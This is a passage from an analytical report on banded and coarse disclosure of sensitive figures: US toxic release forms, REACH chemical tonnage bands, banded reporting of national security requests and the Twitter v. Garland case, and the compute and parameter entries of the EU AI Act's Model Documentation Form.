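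A rival would learn more from the ratio. If it had independent estimates of both models' compute, each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, it could use the ratio to combine them, reducing the uncertainty to a factor of about 2.2. If the older model's compute were public, the rival could calculate the newer model's almost exactly. A ratio of 1.1 would also suggest that the developer's growth had stalled, which might be the fact it most wanted to hide. The developer would also have to say which model it was comparing against, since a small, cheap predecessor would make the increase look much larger.

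### Trade secrets cover the name of the chemical

A company can claim only the chemical's identity as a trade secret on its form. It then gives the public a generic name, such as "chlorinated aromatic", and must still report the quantities.

This line probably exists because a chemical's identity can reveal a recipe, while the amount a plant releases usually can't. The amount is also what neighbors most need to know. Competitors would probably most like to know the quantity made or used, but that isn't on Form R, so companies have nothing to claim as a trade secret there. Withholding the identity does leave the public less informed, because the danger of 900 pounds of "chlorinated aromatic" depends on which one it is.

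Suppliers' secrecy can also leave a facility unsure whether it has to report. In one of EPA's examples, a plant uses 12,000 pounds of a solvent containing n-hexane, a listed chemical. The safety data sheet says only that the solvent is at least 50% n-hexane and that 20% is something else. The n-hexane content is therefore between 50% and 80%, and EPA recommends using the midpoint of 65%. This gives 7,800 pounds, which is below the 10,000-pound reporting threshold. Using the midpoint doesn't change the outcome here, since even 80% would be only 9,600 pounds. But if the plant had used 14,000 pounds of solvent, the n-hexane could have been anywhere from 7,000 to 11,200 pounds. Using the midpoint of 9,100 pounds, the plant would not have had to report, even though it might have exceeded the threshold.

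### The 2006 rule and its reversal

Since 1995, facilities with small amounts of waste have been able to file the much shorter Form A instead of Form R. The facility gives its name and the chemical's, and certifies that the total waste, including anything recycled or treated, was no more than 500 pounds. EPA treats this certification as a range and used to enter the midpoint, 250 pounds, in the database.

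Form A reveals more than Form R in one respect. A facility can use Form A only if it made, processed or otherwise used no more than a million pounds of the chemical. If a company files Form A for a chemical it makes, rivals can infer that it probably made between 25,000 and a million pounds, whereas Form R implies no upper limit.

In December 2006 EPA raised the Form A limit for most chemicals to 5,000 pounds of total waste, of which up to 2,000 could be releases. It also opened Form A to PBT chemicals other than dioxins, if the facility released none and had no more than 500 pounds of other waste. The midpoint for most chemicals rose to 1,000 pounds, so the database figure for a plant that released 100 pounds and filed Form A both before and after the change would have quadrupled.

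EPA argued that little would be lost. Even if every eligible facility switched, the detailed reports that disappeared would cover 5.7 million pounds of releases, or 0.14% of the national total. GAO used the 2005 data to look at the same change locally:

- About 22,200 of nearly 79,000 Form Rs, or 28%, could become Form As.
- 3,565 facilities could stop reporting any quantities.
- Residents of more than 1,700 counties could lose the details for at least one chemical, and in 64 counties they could lose them for every chemical.

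One of the facilities was a fuel terminal in Los Angeles County that released 13 chemicals into the air, including benzene. It released less than 2,000 pounds of each, so it could have moved all of them to Form A.

These were the largest possible losses, and GAO estimated them before anyone could see how facilities would respond. Under the old limit, facilities had used Form A in only about 54% of the cases that seemed eligible. At that rate, the new limit would have eliminated roughly 12,000 detailed reports. Even so, GAO had the better measure of harm for a database meant to inform communities, because knowing that the fuel terminal's benzene is a tiny share of the national total doesn't help someone who lives beside it.

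EPA's outside science advisers warned that figures would no longer be comparable over time or between facilities, and that studies of pollution and health would have less variation in the data to work with. Among the state officials who handled the data, 23 expected the new limit for ordinary chemicals to harm communities' right to know, 11 expected no effect and 4 expected a benefit.

EPA estimated that the rule would save about $6 million a year, or 3% of the total hours spent on reporting. Sullivan, in *Testimony of Thomas M. Sullivan*, strongly supported the rule on behalf of the Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. GAO thought the saving was overstated. A newer engineering analysis for EPA found that an experienced filer needed about 7 hours to do the calculations and complete Form R for an ordinary chemical, compared with 24.6 in the official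 estimate. Using the newer figures would have reduced the estimated saving by about a quarter. A facility also has to calculate its waste before it can certify that it is under the limit, so most of the work remains even when Form A spares it from reporting the figures. EPA's free reporting software had already saved about twice as much as the rule would, without removing any information.

EPA also argued that the rule would reduce pollution by giving plants an incentive to use better methods of dealing with waste, such as recycling, according to EHS Today's trade-press report *EPA Rule 'Absurd,' Critics Say* (2006). A plant that releases 2,100 pounds might well cut back by 100 to qualify for the shorter form. But a plant that releases 300 pounds could increase its releases to 1,900 and, if its total waste stayed under 5,000, file the same form as before. EPA's economic analysis didn't estimate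 the size of the incentive, so it is hard to say which effect would have been larger.

Congress reversed the expansion in 2009, as GAO had suggested. The limit for Form A is again 500 pounds of total waste, and facilities can't use the form for chemicals of special concern, except for some lead in metal alloys.

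## Chemical tonnage bands in the EU's REACH register

The EU collects figures on how much of a chemical a plant makes, which the Toxics Release Inventory doesn't show. It does so under its main chemicals law, REACH, formally *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). Any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies that make or import more of a substance must find out more about its hazards.

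These duties increase at the boundaries between tonnage bands. Each annex to the law adds tests to those in earlier annexes.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Annexes that apply | Example of a test the last annex adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 10 | VII | Whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria |
| 10 to under 100 | VII and VIII | 28-day toxicity study in rats |
| 100 to under 1,000 | VII to IX | 90-day toxicity study |
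| 1,000 or more | VII to X | Carcinogenicity study, in some cases |

At 10 tonnes or more, a company must also assess the substance's safety and write a report on it. Companies can sometimes offer other evidence instead of a listed test, so a company's final duties may differ from those listed for its band.

ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* for 1,3-dibutyl-2-thiourea required every company subject to Annex VIII to supply the 28-day rat study by January 13, 2025. Companies registered for 12 or 95 tonnes had to comply, but one registered for 9 did not. The band also affects who pays, because ECHA requires companies to share the costs only of information they must submit themselves.

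### Why the position of the edges matters

REACH's testing thresholds all fall at the edges of its tonnage bands, so ECHA can apply the testing rules just as well from a company's band as from its exact tonnage. Companies making 101 and 990 tonnes start from the same list of tests, even though their output differs almost tenfold.

Evenly spaced bands would do much worse. If the edges were at 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 tonnes, a company making 5 tonnes and one making 200 would share the lowest band, although the second has to meet the requirements of two more annexes. Competitors would learn more about the larger companies from the edges at 500 and 750, but those edges wouldn't change anything the regulator does. Evenly spaced bands could match all four legal thresholds only if each band were at most nine tonnes wide (1–10, 10–19 and so on). That would take at least 111 bands between 1 and 1,000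 tonnes, and publishing a large company's band would reveal almost as much as publishing its exact figure.

The edges have to match the legal thresholds, and spacing them by powers of ten doesn't guarantee that. Bands of 3–30, 30–300 and 300–3,000 tonnes would be as wide in proportion as the REACH bands, but each would contain a legal threshold. Compute bands for AI models would likewise need an edge at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

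Matching the bands to the testing thresholds helps only in applying those thresholds. Someone estimating how much of a chemical might reach a river would care about the difference between 101 and 990 tonnes, which fall in the same band. If the EU lowered the 100-tonne threshold to 50, a company's old band of 10–100 would no longer show which tests it had to do. ECHA could still tell, because companies also have to file their actual tonnage.

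### Who sees which figure

Companies report their exact tonnage to ECHA. Article 118 of REACH normally treats releasing it on request as harmful to the company's commercial interests, although ECHA may release it in an emergency that threatens health, safety or the environment.

Article 119 requires ECHA to publish some information on its website whatever the company wants. ECHA must also publish other items, including the "total tonnage band" and the company's name, unless the company explains why publication could hurt its commercial interests and ECHA accepts the explanation. EDF (2012), an American environmental group, describes how ECHA at first kept company names off its website.

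### ClientEarth and ChemSec v ECHA

Campaigners tested these rules at the EU General Court in *ClientEarth v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2015), case T-245/11. In December 2010 ChemSec, a Swedish nonprofit, had asked ECHA about 356 hazardous substances, 311 of which were carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction. It wanted the names of the makers and importers, the precise tonnages and, if it couldn't have those, the total tonnage bands. ECHA refused, and ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, joined ChemSec in challenging the decision.

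ECHA withheld the tonnages mainly because publishing them would reveal companies' market shares to their competitors. It considered even the names valuable market information, because a more transparent market would let companies adapt their behavior to their rivals' position. It also mentioned an effect on "competition law aspects", presumably meaning that companies can collude more easily when they can see one another's output. If so, secrecy would benefit customers somewhat, as well as the companies.

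The campaigners argued that people had a right to know that hundreds of thousands of tonnes of these substances were on the market, handled by workers and used in consumer products. With that knowledge, the public could press companies to switch to safer alternatives. They also argued that the tonnage of a chemical on the market is information about emissions into the environment, and EU law generally puts disclosing such information ahead of commercial interests.

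The court sided with the campaigners on the company names that ECHA still hadn't published, and annulled its refusal to release them. ECHA had by then changed its policy and published the names of 6,611 companies that had registered these substances, so the court didn't need to rule on those. REACH makes names public by default, so ECHA couldn't withhold them on a general presumption of commercial harm. ECHA had also argued that releasing the names would disrupt a review of its publication policy, but the court found that it could have finished the review anyway.

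The campaigners lost their claim for precise tonnages. Article 118 presumes that disclosing them is harmful, so ECHA did not have to prove harm for each of the 356 substances. The campaigners could have rebutted the presumption or shown an overriding public interest, but the court found their arguments too general. It also rejected the argument about emissions, because making or selling a chemical does not in itself release it, and a risk of release is not enough.

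The court added that the campaigners had not explained why the published band wouldn't satisfy the public interest. This is a reasonable point, and a rough idea of the amounts seems enough for the campaigners' argument about public pressure. But ECHA wasn't yet publishing total bands when it refused the request in March 2011. It had only sent ChemSec a hand-compiled table that it said might not be accurate.

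The request for the bands failed because ECHA had not yet decided how to calculate them, and the right of access to EU documents covers only documents that exist. The court therefore didn't settle the campaigners' claim that Article 119 entitles the public to a band for each company.

### What the published band covers

ECHA began publishing total tonnage bands in June 2012 and company names that November. According to *Dissemination and Confidentiality under the REACH Regulation* (2024), ECHA calculates the total for each substance by adding up what each company made or imported, minus what that company exported directly or immediately used to make another chemical. In one of the document's examples, the total is 57,782 tonnes and the published band is 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. If one company had directly exported 50,000 of those tonnes, the total would fall to 7,782 and the band to 1,000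 to 10,000.

The published band can therefore differ from the one that determines a company's duties. If a substance's only maker produces 1,200 tonnes and exports 900 of them, the public sees "100 to 1,000", but the company must meet the Annex X requirements, which apply to the full 1,200.

Adding companies' tonnages together causes a bigger mismatch. ClientEarth's *10 years in* (2017) gives the example of ten companies that each make 10 tonnes of a substance. The published total would be in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. Someone who took this for a single company's band would expect a 90-day toxicity study, which none of the ten has to provide. The REACH bands are well designed for checking whether companies have done their tests, but when several companies have registered a substance, outsiders can't use the published band to check any one of them.

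ClientEarth argues that ECHA has misread the law. Two points support ClientEarth's reading. The bands listed in Article 119 are the same ones that determine each company's duties, and each company that files has its own right to claim confidentiality. However, the word "total" more naturally means a sum over companies. ClientEarth also argues that a pooled band can't be commercially sensitive to any one company, but this is wrong when the pool contains only one or two companies.

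Confidentiality claims can also make the total misleading. Suppose three companies make 600, 500 and 50 tonnes for the EU market, a total of 1,150. If ECHA accepts the largest company's claim and leaves out its tonnage, the total becomes 550, which falls in the next band down. Readers who take that band for the whole market will be wrong, whereas an ordinary coarse figure would only leave them unsure of the exact amount.

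ECHA (2012) originally planned two safeguards against this. Where a company had claimed confidentiality, ECHA would show a figure such as "1+ tonnes", which is true however much the company makes. When adding up the tonnages of four or more companies in a joint registration, it would include the confidential ones, reasoning that the total couldn't then reveal any one company's tonnage. The 2024 description of the calculation includes neither safeguard.

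The minimum of four also gave less protection than it seems to, because one company can account for nearly all of the total. Statistical offices use the p% rule for the same reason. If one of four companies makes 4,850 of 5,000 tonnes, the band for the total is also the band for that company. Publishing it reveals the company's band, though not its exact tonnage, and the company may have asked ECHA to keep that band confidential.

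### Substances with one registrant

When only one company has registered a substance, the total band covers only that company's sales and use within the EU. ECHA normally publishes the company's name too, so a competitor that knew nothing about its output could learn it to within a factor of ten.

Two companies can estimate each other's tonnage by subtracting their own from the published band for their combined tonnage. If the band is 100 to 1,000 tonnes and one company accounts for 950, it can work out that the other accounts for less than 50. If it accounts for only 60, it can work out only that the other accounts for at least 40 and less than 940. The company with 950 tonnes learns much more because its own tonnage is close to the top of the band.

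A company that wants one of these bands withheld has to claim confidentiality, justify the claim and pay a fee, because ECHA has no automatic rule for withholding them, as a statistical office would have. In early 2024 the fee was between €61 and €1,631, depending on the company's size and whether it had registered jointly with others. If ECHA accepts a sole registrant's claim, the website shows "Tonnage data confidential".

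ECHA is more sympathetic to confidentiality claims when there are few competitors, partly because the band could show them the size of a market they otherwise couldn't measure. It also gives more weight to claims about the 1 to 10 tonne band than the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, because it considers the lower band more precise. The lower band is narrower in tonnes, but both span a factor of ten, so a competitor that thinks in proportions learns as much from one as from the other. The better reason for protecting the lower band may be that substances made in small amounts tend to have few makers.

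The system protects only companies that claim confidentiality, and a company that leaves its claim out of a later update may have its information published. ClientEarth complains that ECHA accepts too many claims, citing an acceptance rate of 85% across all types of information. That rate might reflect lax checking, but the fee and the required justification probably also deter companies with weak claims. Because ECHA doesn't publish its reasons for accepting a claim, outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

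### National ranges in the United States

The US EPA also publishes production volumes in ranges, under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Companies generally report to EPA on each site that makes or imports at least 25,000 pounds of a chemical a year. EPA adds up the sites' volumes and often publishes the national total as a range, such as 1 million to under 20 million pounds (about 450 to 9,100 tonnes). The top of that range is 20 times the bottom, compared with ten times for a REACH band.

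EPA requires testing chemical by chemical, so the American ranges don't determine which tests a company must do. A range can show that a chemical is widely used and might deserve attention, but unlike a company's own REACH band, it can't show which safety studies ought to exist.

### Staying just below an edge

Tying duties to thresholds gives companies a reason to stay under them. A company at 98 tonnes that sells 5 more has to meet Annex IX, which could cost more than the extra sales are worth, while a company at 500 tonnes can sell 5 more without new testing. A corporate group might also split its production between two subsidiaries, because the law counts tonnage per registrant. These incentives would exist even if ECHA published exact figures.

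The clearest sign that companies respond to the bands, though an indirect one, is that some lower their registered band after ECHA sends them a draft decision demanding missing tests. After a ruling by its Board of Appeal, ECHA announced in *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022) that it could take such changes into account until it sent the final decision, but that the companies would have to prove their volume. Cefic, the chemical industry's trade association, includes a chapter on changes in tonnage band in its *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1) deadlines* (2025).

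None of this proves that companies hold back production. A company that lowers its band might have lost customers, or might have registered for more than it ever made. Better evidence would be unusually many companies at 9, 99 or 999 tonnes and unusually few just above. The published bands can't show this, because a company at 99 tonnes is in the same band as one at 50. ECHA could look for the pattern in the exact tonnages it holds and publish the result for all substances together without exposing any single company.

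## US national security requests: company transparency reports in bands

Technology companies and the US government openly negotiated the rules for reporting national security requests. The companies wanted to publish how many demands for customer data they received, but the government worried about what terrorists and foreign spies could learn from the counts, so they agreed on reporting in bands.

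The demands come in two main forms. In a national security letter, the FBI asks for records about an account, such as who holds it, but not for the content of messages. An order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also cover content, and usually needs approval from a special court for surveillance inside the United States. The FBI can forbid a company from revealing that it received a letter, and companies generally have to keep FISA orders secret.

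### The 2014 settlement

After Edward Snowden leaked classified documents in 2013, news reports suggested that the government had direct access to technology companies' servers. On June 11 Google asked for permission to publish the total number of national security requests it received, and a week later it petitioned the FISA court. Facebook, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo filed similar motions, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

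That summer the government let companies publish one figure, in bands of 1,000, for all requests, including those from ordinary criminal investigations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response of the United States to Motions for Declaratory Judgment* (2013) argued that this combined figure was safe because an adversary couldn't tell from it whether a company was handing over names or whole messages. The figure let companies show that all the requests together affected a tiny share of their accounts. But the leaks had made people ask about national security requests, and the figure didn't show how many of those there were. A company with 5,300 requests would report "5,000–5,999" whether 5,000 of them concerned national security or none did.

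Google and Microsoft at first wanted to publish one exact total for all their orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. When talks failed, they asked to publish an exact number for each part of the act.

The government and the companies reached a deal on January 27, 2014, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014) sets out. A company could report national security letters, FISA orders for content and FISA orders for other data separately, in bands of 1,000, or report their combined total in bands of 250. Either way, it could give exact numbers for criminal requests. In *Gov't, Internet companies reach deal on disclosure*, Holland (2014) reported that technology companies and privacy advocates praised the compromise, although it didn't allow the companies to disclose everything they wanted.

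### Four formats to choose from

In 2015 Congress put the deal into law in the USA FREEDOM Act and added two formats. The table is based on 50 U.S.C. § 1874. In every format, the company also uses bands of the same width to report how many "customer selectors" (such as email addresses) the requests targeted.

| Width of band | Types of request | Period covered | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
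| 1,000 | Letters, content orders and non-content orders separately, with some detail on the legal basis | 6 months | None for letters, 180 days for FISA orders |
| 500 | Letters, content orders and non-content orders separately | 6 months | None for letters, 180 days for FISA orders |
| 250 | All combined | 6 months | None |
| 100 | All combined | 1 year | 1 year |

In the first two formats, a company must also wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order for a new product. Otherwise, a jump in the count soon after the launch could reveal that the government had started collecting data from the product.

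A company that wants to report in narrower bands has to give less detail about the type of request. This is better for readers who only want the total. Three separate bands of 0–499 allow any total from 0 to 1,497, while the combined band of 0–249 is about a sixth as wide. But a letter asking for a customer's name and an order for the contents of their messages count the same in the combined figure, and most customers would probably care about the difference.

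Reporting in bands of 100 is more precise than reporting in bands of 250, but slower. Two half-year reports of "0–249" put the year's total between 0 and 498. An annual report in bands of 100 can narrow that to 0–99, but not until a year after the period ends.

A company has to choose one format, so readers can't use one set of bands to narrow another, as they did with County Business Patterns. A company that received 520 letters and 40 content orders in six months would report 500–999 letters and 0–499 content orders under the second format, or a total of 500–749 under the third. Anyone who had both reports could work out that it received at most 249 content orders, rather than at most 499.

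AI developers now choose between these formats too. Anthropic uses the annual format and reports that it received 0–99 letters, orders and directives in 2024. OpenAI uses the combined six-month format and reports 0–249 for the second half of 2025, which is a more recent figure but a band two and a half times as wide. Both companies give exact numbers for other government requests. Anthropic could therefore report that it received no emergency requests in the second half of 2025, but it couldn't have reported zero national security requests.

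### Why the lowest band starts at zero

The lowest band in every format includes zero. *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in the main legal challenge to these rules, gives the example of a company that received one content order, three non-content orders and no letters. In bands of 500, the company would report 0–499 for each, and it could not say it had received no letters.

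If the lowest band were 1–99, a company with no requests would have to report zero or leave the line blank, and an adversary would learn from either that the service was probably safe to use. A later change to "1–99" would show that surveillance had begun.

Suppose two companies have both received FISA orders in the past. In the first half of the year, company A receives no requests, while company B receives 240: 150 national security letters, 60 content orders and 30 non-content orders. Neither receives any in the second half.

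| What the company may publish | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bands of 1,000 | 0–999 for each type | 0–999 for each type |
| Separate bands of 500 | 0–499 for each type | 0–499 for each type |
| Combined band of 250 | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| Combined annual band of 100 | 0–99 | 200–299 |

Only the annual format distinguishes the two companies, and it does so at least a year after the fact. This hurts A's customers, because A can't tell them that nobody asked for their data.

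The bands hide some changes much better than others. If company A goes from 0 requests in one six-month period to 240 in the next, its combined band stays at 0–249. If company B goes from 240 to 260, its band moves to 250–499, and readers might think its requests had doubled. The bands work well for the government, which mainly wants to hide changes like A's.

Other figures in a report can still reveal whether a count in the 0–999 band is zero. In early 2014 Yahoo reported 0–999 national security letters affecting 1,000–1,999 accounts, according to *Microsoft, Facebook, Google and Yahoo Release US Surveillance Requests*, a news story reposted by Transcend. Yahoo must have received at least one letter, since at least 1,000 accounts were affected. This hardly matters for Yahoo, because nobody would have thought such a large email provider received none.

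The law's wording may cause a bigger leak. The law applies to companies under a duty of secrecy, so a company that has never received a letter or order seems free to say so. If every such company said so, readers could infer that any company reporting "0–99" had received at least one at some point. Bands that include zero protect a company best when companies with a count of zero also use them.

### Twitter's challenge

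Twitter wasn't among the companies that settled. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the requests it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros, along with separate ranges of 100 starting at 1–99 and combined ranges of 25 starting at 1–24. Under the combined ranges, Company B would have reported 225–249.

The FBI replied that the numbers were classified. It also objected to fractions and percentages, but would let Twitter say that the requests affected an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. The distinction makes sense if the number of users is public. If a company with 240 million users says that requests affected 0.0001% of them, readers can calculate that 240 users were affected, whereas "infinitesimally small" could mean 24 or 2,400.

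Twitter sued in October 2014, arguing that the restrictions violated its right to free speech under the First Amendment. The government answered with statements from FBI officials, some of them classified. In the public version, one official explained what exact counts would tell adversaries:

- A rise or fall over time would show whether the government was paying more or less attention to a platform.
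- Separate counts for content and other data would show what kind of information it was collecting there.
- The presence or absence of a type of order would show what it was able to collect, and when it had started.

Adversaries could then move to services that seemed safe. The official added that other companies would ask to publish the same details, letting adversaries compare platforms. Twitter objected that the government should have judged its report individually. The Ninth Circuit answered that an individual assessment can consider what a reader could learn by combining Twitter's figures with those of other companies. Statistical offices use the same reasoning when they check whether a cell's value could be worked out from the rest of its table.

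The court accepted that Twitter had a free speech interest and applied strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Nobody disputed that national security was a compelling interest, so the remaining question was whether the restrictions were narrowly tailored. The judges upheld the restrictions in March 2023, relying mainly on the classified statements. One judge agreed with the result but thought the public statements were enough.

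Twitter also wanted the procedural protections that the Supreme Court required in a 1965 case about film censorship, including a rule that the censor, not the speaker, must go to court. The Ninth Circuit held that these protections didn't apply, partly because the restriction covered only information Twitter had received from the government. In 2008, under an earlier version of the law, another appeals court had required such protections for secrecy orders attached to individual national security letters.

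The public evidence gives good reasons for starting the bands at zero and hiding the type of request, but it explains much less about why a range of 100 is safe when a range of 25 isn't. The classified statements may explain the difference, but nobody outside the government and the courts can tell, because even Twitter's lawyer, who had passed a background check, couldn't see them. Any fixed width will be somewhat arbitrary, and the court noted that the restriction doesn't have to be perfectly tailored.

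EFF called the ruling disappointing and dangerous, and warned that it could let the government censor other unwilling participants in investigations. X Corp., formerly Twitter, appealed and said it was critical for the justices to set clear standards, according to Raymond (2024), *US Supreme Court rejects X Corp's surveillance disclosure challenge*. By then, the dispute over six months of data had lasted more than nine years. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 8, 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *X Corp. v. Garland*), which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

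### Exact numbers for the whole country

While companies report in bands, the government publishes exact national counts of orders and estimates of how many people or organizations they target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025 under Section 702 of FISA, which covers foreigners abroad, up from 291,824 in 2024.

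National totals are useful for debating how much surveillance there should be. When Congress decides whether to renew Section 702, as it must periodically, it needs to know the scale of the program more than Yahoo's share of it. An adversary choosing an email provider needs figures for individual providers more than the total. In its 2013 brief, the U.S. Department of Justice defended national totals on the ground that they didn't reveal which providers were under surveillance. But a customer can learn little from them about any one provider.

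National totals also show that the width of the bands adds little protection. ODNI counted one order for pen registers (devices that record whom someone contacts) and three for business records in 2025. These are the two kinds of FISA order for non-content data, so a company that reported "0–499" non-content orders for part of that year almost certainly received between 0 and 4, though the band still hides whether it received any. For 2023, ODNI reported no pen-register orders, so the public could tell that no company had received one, even though a company under a duty of secrecy could not have said so itself.

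Exact totals would be riskier for AI than for FISA orders, because a large AI developer could subtract its own share from a total to learn the combined figure for everyone else. A terrorist group doesn't contribute to the national count of FISA orders, so it has no share to subtract.

### Whose secret it is

Counts of orders received reveal what the government is doing and are not trade secrets. Technology companies fought to publish more of them because they were losing their customers' trust over the secrecy, so they could be expected to push for the narrowest bands the law allowed. With training compute or model size, the developer usually wants secrecy and the government wants the figure, which gives the developer a reason to push for the widest band.

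The Ninth Circuit's reasoning doesn't apply to free speech challenges to AI disclosure laws either. The court allowed the government to stop a company from publishing information that came from the government, whereas those challenges concern whether a state can make a developer publish its own information.

Bands that start at zero would also suit few AI figures. They hide whether a figure is zero, which is pointless for a frontier model's training compute because everyone knows it is large. If a developer reported "0–99" serious safety incidents, the band would hide whether there had been any, which is probably the first thing a regulator would want to know.

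## The EU Model Documentation Form: one figure at three levels of detail

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model must document how it built the model. The *Model Documentation Form* is a template for this. Some figures appear twice, once precisely and once coarsely, because the documentation has several kinds of reader. These include the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models; national authorities, which supervise high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants; and "downstream providers", which build products on someone else's model.

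The form is an appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency rules. Meta and the large Chinese developers aren't on the list, but the AI Act still requires them to keep documentation for models they offer in the EU, except for open-source models that don't pose a systemic risk.

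### Who may see which entry

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures, e.g. 2.4×10^25 FLOP | Order of magnitude, e.g. 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Parameters | Two significant figures, e.g. 7.3×10^10 | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Data points, such as tokens | Two significant figures, e.g. 1.5×10^13 | One significant figure, e.g. 3×10^13 | Nothing |
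| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The numbers of significant figures are minimums. The eight parameter ranges are 1–500 million, 500 million–5 billion, 5–15 billion, 15–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–500 billion, 500 billion–1 trillion, and more than 1 trillion.

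Developers are supposed to give downstream providers their version without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request its version, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for entries strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly to check a high-risk system whose maker didn't build the underlying model. Officials must keep the information they receive confidential. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing it, so the coarse figures go to national authorities and downstream providers, whereas REACH's tonnage bands are public.

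Signatories also promise to supply any additional information that the AI Office or a national authority needs for its legal tasks. An authority that received only the coarse version could apparently get the exact compute if it had a good reason to want it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to document models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and that refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could also recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

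The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that some leading developers had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models in use, and that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright. The commissioner didn't mention training compute.

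Few officials can use the form's figures yet. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be its single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The rules for high-risk systems, the main reason for national authorities to ask for the form, don't apply until December 2027.

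A completed form doesn't prove compliance either. Only official technical standards give a company a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission hasn't yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

### What "10^25" shows about the threshold

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

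National authorities see the compute only "up to its order of magnitude", and the form doesn't say whether developers should round down to a power of ten or round to the nearest one. A model listed at "10^25" has therefore reached the threshold if the developer rounded down, but may be below it if the developer rounded to the nearest power.

The EU's thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25, and the 10^26 in the revoked US order, are all powers of ten. Rounding to the nearest power of ten puts each threshold in the middle of a band, so a model reported at 10^25 could be on either side of that threshold. Rounding down puts each threshold at the edge of a band, so one sentence of instructions on the form would make the coarse figure usable for checking whether a model reaches a threshold.

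It would probably hold at a higher threshold too. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended 10^26 FLOP because the current threshold would cover too many models. Its projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. But the study also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run took 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5×10^25, which lies inside a band whether developers round or truncate their figures.

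Even with a clear rule, a small difference near an edge can look large. A model with training compute of 9.8×10^24 would appear as "10^24" and one with 1.02×10^25 as "10^25", so a 4% difference would look tenfold. Developers can't measure training compute that precisely. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8×10^25 from a simple formula, about 6% lower than the 4.06×10^25 they got from a detailed calculation.

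There is also some doubt about which compute to count. The Act's recitals list generating synthetic training data among the activities that count toward the total. Under Erben and colleagues' principle, it would not count, because a developer can reuse the data to train other models. If a developer used 9×10^24 FLOP for training and 2×10^24 for generating synthetic data, the model would exceed the threshold only if the synthetic data compute counted.

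None of this matters much while the AI Office applies the threshold, because the office can get the precise figure. A national authority checking a recruitment program mostly needs to know how the developer chose its data and looked for bias, and it can see those entries in the same detail as the AI Office. It probably doesn't need even an order of magnitude for compute.

The AI Office can make better use of the extra digit by checking whether developers have under-reported their compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that it investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A figure given only to the nearest order of magnitude would hide most cases of under-reporting, because an order of magnitude covers well over a year of growth in frontier training compute.

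### Compute from the energy figure

National authorities get the energy used for training to two significant figures, which can reveal much of what the coarse compute entry hides. Suppose the developer of the 2.4×10^25 FLOP model from the first section reports 2.0×10^4 megawatt-hours. One megawatt-hour is 3.6×10^9 joules, so the total is

2.0×10^4 × 3.6×10^9 = 7.2×10^13 joules.

To turn this into compute, a reader has to assume something about the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of its peak, it does 4×10^14 useful operations per second. The chip itself draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, giving about 1,380 watts. Then

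4×10^14 ÷ 1,380 ≈ 2.9×10^11 FLOP per joule

7.2×10^13 × 2.9×10^11 ≈ 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

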